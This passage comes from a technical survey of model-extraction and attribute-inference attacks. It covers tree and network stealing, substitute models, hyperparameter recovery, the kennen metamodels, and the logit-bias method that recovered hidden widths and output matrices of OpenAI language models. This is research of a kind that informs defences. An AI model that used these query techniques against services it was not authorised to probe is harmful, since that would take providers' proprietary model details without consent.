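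BigML let its users charge others for predictions from decision trees, which ask a series of questions about the input and end at a "leaf" with a fixed answer. A tree's output stays constant over regions of inputs and then jumps, so there are no useful equations to solve. But BigML returned a confidence value with each label, and the two together often identified the leaf. The researchers changed one feature of the input at a time and watched for a different label and confidence value, which let them trace the questions leading to each leaf. They exactly recovered a tree with 26 leaves, using 1,150 queries over about ten and a half minutes.

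Tramèr and colleagues found that returning only labels, an obvious defence, increases the number of queries an attack needs but doesn't prevent it. For two-class logistic regression, Lowd and Meek's method needed about 2,050 queries on average, fifty times as many as solving equations. Repeatedly retraining a copy on labels for inputs near its current decision boundary took 827 queries to pass 99% agreement with the target. Networks with a hidden layer were harder to copy. After an average of 108,200 queries, the copies agreed with their targets on 99.16% of test inputs and 98.24% of uniformly random ones, and choosing queries near the boundary barely helped. With that many queries, an attacker who pays for each one might do better to use the service as intended.

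### Giving up on the weights

A substitute model only has to imitate the target's outputs, so it can have any architecture. Most published attacks train substitutes, according to Oliynyk and colleagues.

Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, trained substitutes using labels alone. For a digit classifier, their attacker begins with about ten pictures of each digit, asks the target for labels and trains a network on them. The attacker then uses the substitute to calculate how each pixel affects the score of the target's label, and shifts every pixel a fixed step accordingly. Each picture produces one new picture, so the collection doubles each round. The new pictures lie in directions where the output is changing, so their labels are more informative. Querying the target with random noise had not worked at all.

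The researchers built their substitute to create adversarial examples. A network hosted by the company MetaMind misclassified 84.24% of these altered pictures. The number, type and size of the substitute's layers made relatively little difference. This helps an attacker, but it also means that a successful substitute reveals almost nothing about the target's architecture.

Knockoff Nets, a method by Orekondy and colleagues, assumes even less. According to *Extraction of Complex DNN Models* (2019), the attacker doesn't know the target's architecture, its training data or even what its classes mean. The attacker sends the target ordinary photographs from a public collection such as ImageNet, records the full list of probabilities for each one, and uses them to train a publicly available network already trained to recognise images. A survey, *Privacy Inference Attacks and Defenses in Cloud-based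 Deep Neural Network* (2021), reports that the method worked well across different architectures, provided the target and the copy both started from pre-trained networks.

### Recovering a training setting

Equations can also reveal how someone trained a model, if the attacker already knows a good deal about the training. Wang and Gong (2018), in *Stealing Hyperparameters in Machine Learning*, recover the strength of regularisation, a penalty that discourages large weights. Training with it minimises

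$$L(w) + \lambda R(w),$$

where L measures the errors on the training data, R measures the size of the weights and λ sets the balance. Finding a good λ usually means training many trial models, so it can be the most expensive part of the job.

A smooth function has zero slope in every direction at its lowest point. If training reached the lowest point of L + λR, then for each weight, the slope of L plus λ times the slope of R equals zero. An attacker who knows the training data and the weights can calculate both slopes, which leaves λ as the only unknown.

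A model with one weight shows how this works. Suppose the training data are the points (1, 3) and (2, 6), and the model predicts y = wx. Without a penalty the best weight would be 3. With squared errors and the penalty λw², the condition for a zero slope is

$$\lambda w = 1(3 - w) + 2(6 - 2w) = 15 - 5w.$$

If training returned w = 2.5, then λ = 2.5/2.5 = 1. The further the weight falls below 3, the stronger the penalty was. A model with thousands of weights gives thousands of equations for the same λ, and Wang and Gong take the value that best fits all of them.

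The result is exact if the weights are exactly at a minimum, and for small deviations the error grows in proportion to the distance from it. The method was therefore most accurate for ridge regression, where a formula gives the minimum directly. It also worked on small three-layer neural networks, but less accurately, because gradient descent usually stops a little short of the minimum.

Wang and Gong used the attack to save money on Amazon's service, which kept both the weights and λ private. They had the service train a logistic regression on 3% of a bank's marketing data, recovered the weights with Tramèr's method from 200 queries, and calculated λ. They then paid for a single training run on all the data with λ set to that value. This cost $0.16 instead of $1.02, and the model's accuracy was within 1% of the full-price version's. Spending about the same amount on training with 15% of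 the data gave a model about 5% less accurate.

The attacker in this scenario is the customer who supplied the training data and chose the algorithm. Someone with only query access to a stranger's network knows neither, and can't calculate the slope without the data. Wang and Gong also leave for future work the architecture and the number of examples per training step, neither of which appears in the equation as an unknown.

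### The width of a language model

One fact about a large language model's architecture follows from simple algebra. A language model reads text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. Its last hidden layer produces a list of h numbers, where h is the hidden width, and a final matrix turns these into one logit for each token in the vocabulary. The vocabulary is much larger than the hidden width. GPT-4's vocabulary has around 100,000 tokens, while typical models have hidden widths of a few thousand.

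A long list of logits calculated from a short list of numbers can't vary freely. Suppose a model has a hidden width of 2 and a vocabulary of four tokens, and its final matrix turns hidden values a and b into the logits (a, b, a + b, 2a − b). The third logit always equals the sum of the first two. Any two logit vectors that aren't multiples of each other can be scaled and added to produce all the others, so the logits fill only a two-dimensional part of a four-dimensional space. In general, the logits of a model with hidden width h span at most h dimensions. Collecting logit vectors until new ones stop adding dimensions therefore reveals h.

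Two groups published this idea in March 2024. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) presented it as an attack in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, also saw it as a way for customers to check on providers. Both groups count dimensions using singular values, which measure how far a set of vectors extends in each independent direction. The singular values for unused directions should be exactly zero, but rounding makes them slightly larger, so the researchers look for a sudden drop in the values.

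Carlini, Paleka and colleagues tested the method on six open models whose widths are public. It came within one of the true width for five of them, including a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA, for which it gave 8,192. For the smallest GPT-2, which has a width of 768, it gave 757. Further analysis showed that this model uses only 757 dimensions. The method measures the dimensions a model uses, which can be fewer than its designers provided.

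Commercial services did not return whole lists of logits, but OpenAI's returned log-probabilities for the five most likely tokens and let users add a chosen number, called a logit bias, to the logits of particular tokens. Together, these features made it possible to find how far every token's logit was from the top token's. Suppose the top token has a logit of 12 and an unlikely token has a logit of 3. Adding a bias of 20 raises the unlikely token's logit to 23, so both tokens appear in the response. Converting logits to log-probabilities subtracts the same amount from each, so the difference between them is still 11. Subtracting the bias of 20 gives −9, the true difference between 3 and 12. Each query can do this for four tokens, and further queries cover the rest.

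With OpenAI's permission, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues tried this on five of its models. They found widths of 1,024 for ada, 2,048 for babbage and 1,536 for babbage-002, for one or two dollars each. They also found the widths of two versions of gpt-3.5-turbo, for 200 and 800 dollars. OpenAI confirmed all five widths and asked the researchers not to publish the last two.

Finlayson and colleagues published an estimate for a different version of gpt-3.5-turbo. They collected nearly 6,000 answers, and the drop came between 4,600 and 4,650. From this they guess that the width is 4,096, reasoning that faulty answers would inflate the count and that widths are traditionally powers of two. The first reason is sound, but the second is weak because babbage-002's confirmed width of 1,536 is not a power of two. They also suggest that the model has about 7 billion active parameters, which assumes that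 it resembles known models of width 4,096.

From the same data, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues also recovered the final matrix of ada and babbage, for $4 and $12, up to multiplication by an unknown h × h matrix. This ambiguity arises whenever one linear step follows another with no activation function between them. Finlayson and colleagues point out that the space of possible logits can also serve as a model's signature. In tests on the open Pythia models, even successive snapshots from the same training run had distinguishable spaces. A customer could therefore notice if a provider quietly replaced its model. If the logits changed but the space did not, the likely explanation would be a new hidden prompt or an update to only part of the network.

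Carlini, Paleka and colleagues warned OpenAI and Google before publishing, and both companies changed their interfaces in response. The prices and query counts above apply to the services as they were in early 2024. Even when log-probabilities are hidden, an attacker who can set a logit bias can work out a token's logit by raising its bias until it becomes the top choice. The best version of this attack needed 3.7 queries per logit, compared with a quarter of a query when log-probabilities are visible. Removing the logit bias blocks every method in both papers, but customers use that feature to ban unwanted words. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues warn that other settings, such as the one controlling randomness, might leak the same information.

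Whether a model is exposed in 2026 therefore depends on the service. The attack needs an interface that lets users reconstruct logits, and a model whose last step is a single matrix from a narrow layer to a large vocabulary. Even then, the attack recovers no weights beyond that matrix. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues saw no obvious way to extend the algebra through the earlier layers, which contain activation functions and attention.

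## Predicting attributes with a classifier trained on other networks

Equation solving leaves most of a network's architecture and training settings unknown. To predict these attributes, Oh and colleagues (ICLR 2018) trained thousands of networks with known attributes and recorded each one's outputs for the same queries. They then used these records to train a classifier, which they called a metamodel.

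A metamodel is trained by ordinary supervised learning, but its training examples are networks with known attributes rather than, say, pictures with known labels. Once it is trained, an attacker sends the queries used in training to someone else's network and feeds the outputs to the metamodel, which predicts that network's attributes.

The 2019 chapter by Oh and colleagues in the book *Explainable AI* restates the method as a way to diagnose someone else's model. The 2018 paper tests how much the method can reveal about classifiers of handwritten digits.

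### An earlier metamodel with full access

Ateniese, Felici and colleagues had already trained a classifier on other classifiers in *Hacking Smart Machines with Smarter Ones* (2013), to investigate training data. They reasoned that competing products often use the same well-known algorithms, so the better product may owe its advantage to better data.

In one experiment, the researchers tried to determine whether a speech recogniser had been trained only on people with an Indian accent. They trained some recognisers on such speakers and others on speakers with different accents. Each recogniser stored a set of means and variances for each basic sound of English. The researchers put each sound's numbers in one row of a table, labelled the row "Indian" or "not Indian", and trained a decision tree on the rows. It classified 922 of 1,016 new rows correctly. When they kept only the five sounds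 that differed most between accents, the tree classified 306 of 314 correctly and shrank from more than 800 nodes to 21.

Another experiment used 70 classifiers of internet traffic, half of them trained on visits to Google's search engine. The decision tree correctly predicted whether a classifier belonged to that half about 96% of the time. But these classifiers were support vector machines, which keep some of their training examples as part of the model, so the tree's input included some of the training data.

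Both experiments made the task easier than it would be in practice. The training sets were deliberately one-sided, and the scores are for single rows, not whole classifiers. Most importantly, Ateniese and colleagues assumed complete access to the classifier, arguing that companies often ship one inside their software and an expert can extract it. Oh and colleagues gave their metamodel only the outputs, and asked it about architecture and optimisation as well as training data.

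### A dataset of 11,282 networks

A metamodel needs thousands of trained networks as examples, so each network has to be quick to train. Oh and colleagues chose MNIST, a standard collection of small greyscale images of handwritten digits, with 60,000 for training. A classifier for these images takes about five minutes to train on one graphics processor. The researchers called their collection of classifiers MNIST-NETS.

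Each network has two to four convolutional layers, followed by two to four fully connected layers and a final layer that gives one score per digit. The kernel size, which is the size of the filters in the convolutional layers, is either 3 × 3 or 5 × 5. Some networks also use max-pooling, which divides a convolutional layer's output into 2 × 2 squares and keeps only the largest number in each. The activation function is ReLU, tanh, or one of two ReLU variants, PReLU and ELU, which can return negative numbers where ReLU returns zero.

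Some networks use dropout, which switches off a random selection of neurons at each training step so that the network doesn't rely too much on any one of them. Oh and colleagues list dropout under architecture, but it normally operates only during training. When a customer queries the trained network, all the neurons are on, so dropout can affect the answer only through the weights it helped to produce.

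The researchers also varied the training. They used three optimisation algorithms (SGD, Adam and RMSprop, all forms of gradient descent) and three batch sizes, meaning 64, 128 or 256 examples per training step. Each network learned from the whole training set, one of its two halves, or one of its four quarters, which makes seven possible data splits. Multiplying the options for activation, dropout, max-pooling, kernel size, convolutional layers, fully connected layers, algorithm, batch size and data split gives

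$$4 \times 2 \times 2 \times 2 \times 3 \times 3 \times 3 \times 3 \times 7 = 18{,}144$$

combinations. Each could also start from any of 1,000 random seeds, which fix the starting weights and the order of the examples. The researchers picked 10,000 of these 18 million possible networks at random and trained them, which took 40 days of processor time.

They discarded every network with less than 98% accuracy, because nobody was likely to use it, which left 8,582. They then grouped networks that differed only in their random seed into ensembles, which combine several networks to give a single answer. This added 2,700 models, for a total of 11,282.

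The tenth attribute is whether the model is an ensemble. The last two, which follow from the others, are the size of the training set (all, half or a quarter) and the number of parameters, in eight steps from 2¹⁴ (about 16,000) to 2²¹ (about 2 million).

Discarding the weak networks also removed a possible shortcut. If networks with tanh made many more mistakes than networks with ReLU, a metamodel could distinguish them from their error rates alone. In MNIST-NETS, the median accuracy hardly differs between the values of most attributes. The amount of training data matters slightly more, with a median of 99.0% for networks trained on the full training set and 98.5% for those trained on a quarter of it.

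In the main experiments, Oh and colleagues randomly split the models into a meta-training set of 5,000 and a test set of 1,000 black-box targets. This split favours the metamodel because every target's attributes come from the list the metamodel trained on, and a target may differ from a meta-training model only in its random seed. The split can also put an ensemble in one set and its members in the other. The researchers ran separate tests on targets that differ more from the training networks.

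### Fixed pictures and a trained reader

Oh and colleagues developed three versions of the metamodel, all called kennen, which they say means "to know" in German and "to dig out" in Korean. The simplest is kennen-o, where the "o" stands for output.

Suppose one query is a picture of a 4 that looks a little like a 9. One network gives probabilities of 0.97 for 4 and 0.02 for 9, while another gives 0.80 and 0.15. Both classify the picture as a 4, but the second does so with less confidence. If networks with dropout tended to be less confident on pictures like this one, lower confidence would be evidence of dropout. The evidence from one picture would be weak, but a hundred pictures might be enough to tell whether a network uses dropout.

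The researchers pick 100 MNIST pictures at random and use the same ones, in the same order, for every network. Each network outputs ten probabilities per picture, which makes a list of 1,000 numbers. The metamodel is a neural network that takes this list as input. It has two hidden layers of 1,000 neurons, followed by twelve separate output layers, one for each attribute.

Let x¹, …, xⁿ be the queries, f a network in the meta-training set, and yᵃ the true value of its attribute a. Writing m for the metamodel and θ for its weights, training looks for

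$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{f}\left[\sum_{a=1}^{12} L\Big(m_\theta^{a}\big(f(x^1), \dots, f(x^n)\big),\, y^a\Big)\right].$$

The symbol 𝔼 stands for the average over the networks. The penalty L is the cross-entropy, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the metamodel assigned to the true value. If a network has dropout, the penalty is 0.11 when the metamodel gives "dropout" a probability of 0.9, and 2.30 when it gives 0.1. Gradient descent adjusts θ to make the total penalty small.

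Because kennen-o uses only outputs, it would also work on targets that aren't neural networks. It is hard to detect, since its queries are ordinary pictures of digits, which a digit classifier's owner expects to receive.

### One picture for one attribute

Random pictures may not be the most revealing, so the second version, kennen-i ("i" for input), designs a single picture for which the target's output gives the value of one attribute. It uses no separate network to interpret the outputs.

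To tell whether a network has max-pooling, the researchers look for a picture that networks with max-pooling classify as the digit 1 and networks without it classify as the digit 0.

The researchers start with an ordinary MNIST picture and run it through the meta-training networks. They want networks with max-pooling to classify it as 1 and those without to classify it as 0, so the cross-entropy penalty depends on the probability each network gives its target digit. For example, if a network with max-pooling gives 1 a probability of only 0.1, the penalty is 2.30. Because the researchers know each network's weights, they can calculate how a small change to each pixel would affect the penalty. They then shift the pixels in the direction that reduces the average penalty, and reset any brightness outside the valid range from 0 to 1 to the nearest limit. They repeat this for 200 passes through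 the meta-training set.

The finished picture no longer looks like a natural digit. The researchers send it to the target and look at the top label. They conclude that the target has max-pooling if the label is 1 and that it doesn't if the label is 0. This was right for 94.8% of the targets, using one query per target.

In symbols, the method solves

$$\min_{x}\; \mathbb{E}_{f}\big[L\big(f(x),\, y^a\big)\big],$$

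where x must be a valid picture. Training a digit classifier involves nearly the same calculation, with the roles of picture and network exchanged. Normally the pictures stay fixed while the weights change, and the correct answer is the digit shown. In kennen-i the networks stay fixed while the picture changes, and the correct answer is the digit that stands for the attribute.

The technique resembles making adversarial examples. An adversarial example made on a copy should also fool the original, whereas this picture has to produce different answers from two groups of networks.

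The attacker needs gradients to design the picture, so the meta-training set can contain only models through which the attacker can calculate them. Gradients from the target aren't needed. But each picture reveals only one attribute, and that attribute can't have more than ten values because a digit classifier has only ten possible answers. A provider that checks incoming pictures might also notice one that looks nothing like a digit.

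The third version, kennen-io, designs the pictures and trains a reader for the outputs:

$$\min_{x^1, \dots, x^n}\; \min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{f}\left[\sum_{a=1}^{12} L\Big(m_\theta^{a}\big(f(x^1), \dots, f(x^n)\big),\, y^a\Big)\right].$$

The objective differs from that of kennen-o only in that it is also minimised over the pictures. The researchers first train the reader on ordinary pictures, as in kennen-o, for 200 passes. For the next 200, they switch every 50 passes between updating the pictures and updating the reader. Training the reader first keeps the process stable, because otherwise the pictures would be optimised for a reader that couldn't yet predict the attributes. The digits no longer have to stand for attribute values, so one set of pictures can be used to predict all twelve attributes.

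### How often the predictions were right

Oh and colleagues measured accuracy separately for each value of an attribute and averaged the results. When the attribute is the size of the training data, always answering "a quarter" would be right for the 57% of models trained on a quarter of the data, but it scores only 33.3% on this measure.

The table gives the percentage of correct predictions. Kennen-o and kennen-io used 100 queries and full probabilities, and kennen-i used one query and only the top label.

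| Attribute | Chance | kennen-o | kennen-i | kennen-io |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation function | 25.0 | 80.6 | 43.5 | 88.4 |
| Dropout | 50.0 | 94.6 | 77.0 | 95.8 |
| Max-pooling | 50.0 | 94.9 | 94.8 | 99.5 |
| Kernel size | 50.0 | 84.6 | 88.5 | 97.7 |
| Convolutional layers | 33.3 | 67.1 | 54.5 | 80.3 |
| Fully connected layers | 33.3 | 77.3 | 41.0 | 80.2 |
| Number of parameters | 12.5 | 41.7 | 32.3 | 45.2 |
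| Ensemble | 50.0 | 54.0 | 46.5 | 60.2 |
| Optimisation algorithm | 33.3 | 71.8 | 45.7 | 79.3 |
| Batch size | 33.3 | 50.4 | 37.0 | 54.3 |
| Data size | 33.3 | 73.8 | 42.6 | 84.8 |
| Data split | 14.3 | 90.0 | 29.3 | 95.6 |
| **Average** | **34.9** | **73.4** | **52.7** | **80.1** |

Attributes with few options are easier to guess, so comparing raw accuracies can be misleading. Kennen-io was right about ensembles 60.2% of the time and about the number of parameters 45.2% of the time, but the second result is better when accuracy is rescaled so that chance is 0 and perfect prediction is 100. On that scale, kennen-io scores 99 for max-pooling and about 95 for kernel size and data split, but only 37 for the number of parameters, 31 for batch size and 20 for ensembles.

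Max-pooling and kernel size are easy to detect, probably because both change the calculation that turns a picture into scores. They are also the attributes kennen-i predicted best. For kernel size, it was more accurate with a single designed picture than kennen-o was with a hundred ordinary ones. Oh and colleagues suggest that a designed picture works well for these attributes because they concern the spatial structure of the input.

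The results for training settings are more surprising, because they imply that the optimisation algorithm and the batch size leave patterns in the weights regular enough to show up in the outputs of networks with different architectures and random seeds. The pattern is faint for batch size, which the classifier predicts with 54.3% accuracy from three options, well above chance but far from reliable.

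The 95.6% for data split measures only how well a metamodel chooses among seven known sets of pictures, all of which were used to train networks in the meta-training set. An attacker would therefore need to have the candidate datasets already. *DREAM* (2023), which tries to remove this requirement, argues that the requirement seriously limits the method because outsiders can rarely get hold of a target's training data.

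The metamodel's predictions of data size could also be improved by using its predictions of the data split. The split determines the size, since a network trained on the first quarter of the data was trained on a quarter of it. Kennen-o predicted the split correctly 90.0% of the time. Even if its errors were distributed in the worst possible way, inferring the size from the predicted split would have been correct at least 76% of the time, compared with 73.8% for predicting the size directly. The twelve output layers work separately, and nothing forces their predictions to be consistent.

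High accuracy on each attribute doesn't mean that the whole description is usually right. If kennen-io's mistakes on different attributes were independent, it would correctly predict all nine settings that the researchers chose for a network about 22% of the time. The real figure may be higher, because a network that is hard to classify on one attribute may be hard to classify on others too. Random guessing would succeed once in 18,144 attempts. An attacker who wanted to solve for the weights next could use the predictions to decide which architectures to try first, but the first attempt might fail. Solving for the weights also requires the width of each layer, which kennen-io doesn't predict.

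A partial description can be enough for other purposes. Oh (2018), in *Image Manipulation against Learned Models*, a doctoral thesis that includes the metamodel experiments, considers someone who wants to alter a picture so that an unknown network misclassifies it. Let F be the set of networks that the target might be, and let U(T, f) measure how well the alteration T works against network f. A cautious manipulator prepares for the worst case and looks for

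$$\max_{T}\; \min_{f \in F}\; U(T, f).$$

Ruling out some of the networks in F can't worsen this worst case and often improves it. For example, learning that the target has max-pooling removes every network without it. The guarantee holds only if the prediction is right, because a wrong prediction removes the real target from F.

According to a 2022 survey by Oliynyk and colleagues, this was still the only query-based attack that could reveal a target's architecture. They add that it can't be ranked against other attacks for effectiveness because it doesn't produce a copy of the target. To get a copy, the attacker has to add another method, such as training a substitute model with the predicted architecture.

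### Labels, rankings and probabilities

Oh and colleagues also trained kennen-o on coarser outputs, again with 100 ordinary pictures. They gave the metamodel a ranking of all ten digits without scores, only the most likely digit, or only the least likely digit.

| Output for each picture | Average | Dropout | Activation | Data split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All probabilities | 73.4 | 94.6 | 80.6 | 90.0 |
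| Ranking of all ten digits | 69.7 | 93.8 | 63.7 | 86.6 |
| Least likely digit | 54.4 | 80.0 | 48.6 | 51.4 |
| Most likely digit | 39.5 | 56.9 | 31.2 | 30.7 |
| Chance | 34.9 | 50.0 | 25.0 | 14.3 |

Kennen-o keeps about 90% of its advantage over chance when it receives a ranking of the classes instead of their probabilities, so a provider that hid the scores but still listed the classes in order would gain hardly any protection. Accuracy drops most for the activation function, by 17 percentage points, so the exact probabilities seem to matter more for this attribute than for dropout.

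For two attributes, the ranking gave better results than the probabilities. Accuracy on ensembles rose from 54.0% to 62.4%, above kennen-io's 60.2%, and accuracy on the number of parameters rose from 41.7% to 44.1%. Because the probabilities determine the ranking, they contain at least as much information, so kennen-o must have missed some of it. A better metamodel might therefore exceed the accuracies in these experiments.

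Top labels from ordinary pictures are nearly useless for predicting attributes because good digit classifiers almost always agree. Every network in MNIST-NETS is right at least 98% of the time, so any two of them typically disagree on at most four pictures out of 100. No digit is the correct one to rank last, so given a picture of a 3, one network may rank 1 last and another may rank 6 last without affecting the accuracy of either. Networks can also differ somewhat in which digit they rank second without losing accuracy. When Oh and colleagues lengthened the ranking one place at a time, the accuracy of attribute prediction jumped when they included the second digit, and each extra digit from the third onwards helped less.

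A service that gives customers one label gives them the most likely one. In tests by Oh and colleagues on ordinary pictures, 100 of these labels raised average accuracy by just 4.6 percentage points over guessing, and they gave no advantage for several attributes, including kernel size, ensembles and data size. The paper concludes that 100 single-label outputs already reveal a great deal about a black box, but for ordinary pictures this is true only of the least likely label.

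Kennen-i, which also sees only the top label, provides better evidence for the paper's conclusion. With one designed picture per attribute, it averaged 52.7%, well above the 39.5% from a hundred ordinary pictures. Hiding the scores therefore doesn't fully protect a network against someone who can send it designed pictures, at least for max-pooling, kernel size and dropout. For the data split, kennen-i scored 29.3%, slightly below the 30.7% from ordinary pictures.

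### The cost in queries and training

The number of queries is rarely a problem for the attacker. Kennen-o's average accuracy stops improving after about 500 queries, and the first 100 provide most of the gain. Kennen-io's levels off at around 1,000.

The attacker's choice of ordinary pictures also makes little difference. Oh and colleagues trained kennen-o with 100 random sets each of one, ten and a hundred pictures. The choice mattered more for the smaller sets, but even for those the standard deviation was only 1.2 percentage points. At each size, kennen-io beat all 100 random sets, so designing new pictures helps more than searching existing ones for a lucky set.

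The designed pictures are easier to detect, though. Oh and colleagues point out that a method for finding natural-looking pictures that reveal as much would make a strong attack, but leave this for future work.

Building the meta-training set takes most of the computation. The researchers varied its size from 100 to 5,000 networks and found that each addition helped less than the one before, but accuracy was still rising at 5,000. The results table therefore understates what the method can achieve, even for these digit classifiers.

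Equation-solving attacks need more queries than a metamodel but much less computing. Tramèr and colleagues needed thousands of queries to copy a small network but only a few minutes on a laptop, whereas a metamodel takes weeks of computing to prepare and then about a hundred queries per target. Because the same metamodel works on any number of targets of the same kind, the method suits an auditor who has many similar networks to check better than an attacker interested in one.

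Oliynyk and colleagues stress that a metamodel can identify a setting only if the setting influences the target's behaviour and its value appears among the training networks. Kennen has no "none of these" output, so if the target used an activation function other than the four it was trained on, it would still predict one of those four.

### Why outputs carry this information

Oh and colleagues call their results surprising and offer what they describe as a glimpse of why the method works. They represented each of 1,000 target networks by its outputs on 100 ordinary pictures, which made each network a point in a 1,000-dimensional space. They then plotted the points in two dimensions using t-SNE, a technique that tries to keep neighbouring points close together, and coloured them by attribute.

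Networks with tanh and those trained with RMSprop each formed a clear cluster, and the networks also separated into visible groups by dropout. For other attributes, the colours were too mixed to show a pattern in two dimensions. When the researchers used kennen-io's designed images instead, the clusters for max-pooling and kernel size became clearer, which is consistent with the higher accuracy on both. The plots depend partly on a random starting point, so the researchers made each one ten times, with similar results.

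Outputs can contain information about an attribute even when its values look mixed in a two-dimensional plot, because the plot can show only a small part of how points are arranged in 1,000 dimensions. For example, kennen-o predicted the data split correctly 90% of the time, although the split is not among the attributes for which Oh and colleagues report clear clusters.

Oh and colleagues also take the pattern of the metamodel's mistakes as a strong sign that outputs contain real information about quantities such as depth. When the metamodel got the number of layers wrong, it was more likely to confuse two with three, or three with four, than two with four. Its mistakes about the number of parameters and the batch size showed a similar pattern. Kennen-io's mistakes were even more concentrated on neighbouring values than kennen-o's. If the metamodel had memorised unrelated quirks of individual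 networks, there would be no reason to expect this concentration.

This is good evidence that outputs change gradually as a network gets deeper, but it doesn't show what changes. Deeper networks might, for instance, be more confident about unclear pictures, or spread the remaining probability differently among the wrong digits. Either would produce the same pattern of mistakes.

Oh and colleagues say that dropout is easy to predict because networks trained with it form clusters. They don't explain why dropout makes the outputs of so many different networks more similar, saying that a full answer is beyond the scope of their paper. Fefferman's theorem, by contrast, specifies which feature of a tanh network's output gives its depth. Without such an explanation for dropout or batch size, the only way to find out whether a metamodel can predict them in another type of network is to train many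 such networks and try.

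## Attribute prediction on unfamiliar and larger models

The metamodel of Oh and colleagues did well on digit classifiers similar to those it was trained on. But someone else's network may be deeper than any in the meta-training set, trained on different images, or too large for anyone to train thousands like it.

### Targets outside the training range

Oh and colleagues ran harder tests in which the targets had settings that the metamodel had never seen. In one test, the meta-training networks had two or three convolutional layers and every target had four. The metamodel could not predict a layer count that was missing from its training examples, so the researchers scored it only on the other attributes.

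They report the results as normalised accuracy:

$$N = \frac{A_{\text{new}} - C}{A_{\text{usual}} - C} \times 100\%.$$

Here A_new is the average accuracy on the remaining attributes for the unfamiliar targets, A_usual is the average accuracy on the same attributes in the ordinary test, and C is the accuracy of guessing. A score of 100% means the metamodel was as accurate on the unfamiliar targets as in the ordinary test, and 0% means it did no better than guessing. The table compares kennen-o, which uses ordinary pictures as queries, with kennen-io, which designs its own.

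| Meta-training networks | Targets | kennen-o | kennen-io |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 or 3 convolutional layers | 4 convolutional layers | 87.5 | 92.0 |
| 2 or 3 layers of each type | 4 layers of each type | 77.1 | 80.7 |
| SGD or Adam | RMSprop | 83.0 | 88.5 |
| SGD or Adam, batch size 64 or 128 | RMSprop, batch size 256 | 64.2 | 70.0 |
| Trained on two of the quarters of MNIST | Trained on the other two quarters | 83.5 | 89.3 |
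| Trained on a quarter of MNIST | Trained on half or all of it | 81.7 | 86.8 |

Given kennen-io's results in the ordinary test, a normalised accuracy of 92.0% means that it was right about 76.5% of the time on the other eleven attributes, down from 80.1% in that test. The 70.0% for an unfamiliar optimiser and batch size means it was right about 68.5% of the time on the other ten, down from 82.8%.

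The losses are moderate, which suggests that the metamodel learns patterns that hold beyond its training examples. But the score excludes the out-of-range attribute, which the metamodel is bound to get wrong. The tests also change only one or two attributes at a time, and only to a neighbouring or similar value. Oh and colleagues advise training on every value that the target might plausibly have.

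Kennen-io kept more of its accuracy than kennen-o in every test, by about four to six points, even though its pictures were tailored to the meta-training networks and could have depended on their peculiarities. Oh and colleagues leave the reason for future work.

### Recognising families of photograph classifiers

A classifier for ImageNet's photographs takes far longer to train than one for MNIST, so Oh and colleagues used 19 already trained ImageNet classifiers from the software library PyTorch. They belong to five families of architecture: SqueezeNet, VGG, ResNet, DenseNet, and VGG with batch normalisation, which rescales the numbers inside a network to a standard range.

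The metamodel had to predict only the family. In each trial, the researchers set aside one random network from each family as a target and trained kennen-o on the other 14 networks. They averaged the results of 100 trials, pairing each of ten choices of targets with each of ten sets of query photographs. Kennen-o predicted the right family 90.4% of the time with 100 queries and 94.8% with 1,000, compared with 20% for guessing.

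Networks in the same family can differ greatly. The five ResNets have between 21 and 156 layers, and their error rates overlap with those of VGG and DenseNet, so the metamodel can't have relied on accuracy alone to tell these families apart. SqueezeNet can be identified by its error rate alone, because both of its versions get about 42% of photographs wrong, while no other network gets more than 31% wrong.

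The result shows that outputs contain information about architecture in large photograph classifiers as well as small digit classifiers. But the task was easier than in the MNIST experiments, because the meta-training set always included at least one network from the target's family, and kennen-o had to predict only that family, not details such as depth or optimiser. The sample is also small, since the 100 trials all draw on the same 19 networks.

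### Does knowing the family help an attacker?

Oh and colleagues made adversarial images on networks from the predicted family because they expected images made on the target's own family to fool it more often. They tested this on 100 photographs, and the table shows the percentage that each family misclassified.

| Target family | Unaltered photographs | Altered using one network from each family | Altered using the target's own family |
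|---|---|---|---|
| SqueezeNet | 38 | 70 | 64 |
| VGG | 32 | 93 | 96 |
| VGG with batch normalisation | 28 | 93 | 95 |
| ResNet | 30 | 75 | 87 |
| DenseNet | 29 | 80 | 90 |

On average, the targets misclassified 82.2% of photographs when the attacker didn't know the target's family and used several families. This rose to 85.7% when the attacker used the family the metamodel predicted, and to 86.2% with the true family. An attacker with full access to the target reached 100%.

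The metamodel raises the misclassification rate by only 3.5 percentage points on average. With only 100 photographs, a single rate can easily be off by that much through chance. Using the same photographs for every method makes the comparison fairer, but Oh and colleagues give no margin of error. Their conclusion that reverse-engineering makes a network more vulnerable is better supported for ResNet and DenseNet, where knowing the family added 12 and 10 points. For SqueezeNet, the attack on several families worked better than the attack on the known family.

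### DREAM and unknown training data

All the ImageNet classifiers had been trained on ImageNet, and all the digit classifiers on MNIST. *DREAM* shows how much kennen depends on this shared training data. It trained a metamodel on networks that had learned from cartoons, then tested it on three targets with the same architecture, one trained on cartoons, one on photographs and one on sketches. Average accuracy was about 80% for the cartoon target and about 40%, the same as guessing, for the other two. Kennen had worked well on unfamiliar quarters of MNIST, but those contain the same kind of picture as the familiar quarters.

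DREAM assumes that the attacker receives full probabilities and knows which classes the target can output, but has never seen its training data. This is more realistic because services usually list the classes they recognise. The attacker collects pictures of those classes in several styles, or domains, and trains many networks on each. The attacker hopes that patterns common to all these domains will also hold for the target's domain.

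Suppose that dropout makes networks less confident, and that networks trained on sketches are also less confident than those trained on photographs. A metamodel trained only on photograph networks would then misclassify a sketch network without dropout as having it. DREAM is designed to remove the differences between domains while keeping the differences that dropout makes within each one.

It sends every network the same 100 pictures, drawn equally from the domains the attacker has. With seven classes, this gives 700 probabilities per network. A small neural network G, called the generator, condenses them into 128 numbers, or features. For each domain j there is also a discriminator Dʲ, a network that looks at the features and estimates the probability that they came from a network trained on domain j. Writing Oⁱ for the outputs of the networks trained on domain i, the discriminator's training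 maximises

$$V_j = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim O^j}\left[\log D^j(G(x))\right] + \sum_{i \neq j} \mathbb{E}_{x \sim O^i}\left[\log\left(1 - D^j(G(x))\right)\right].$$

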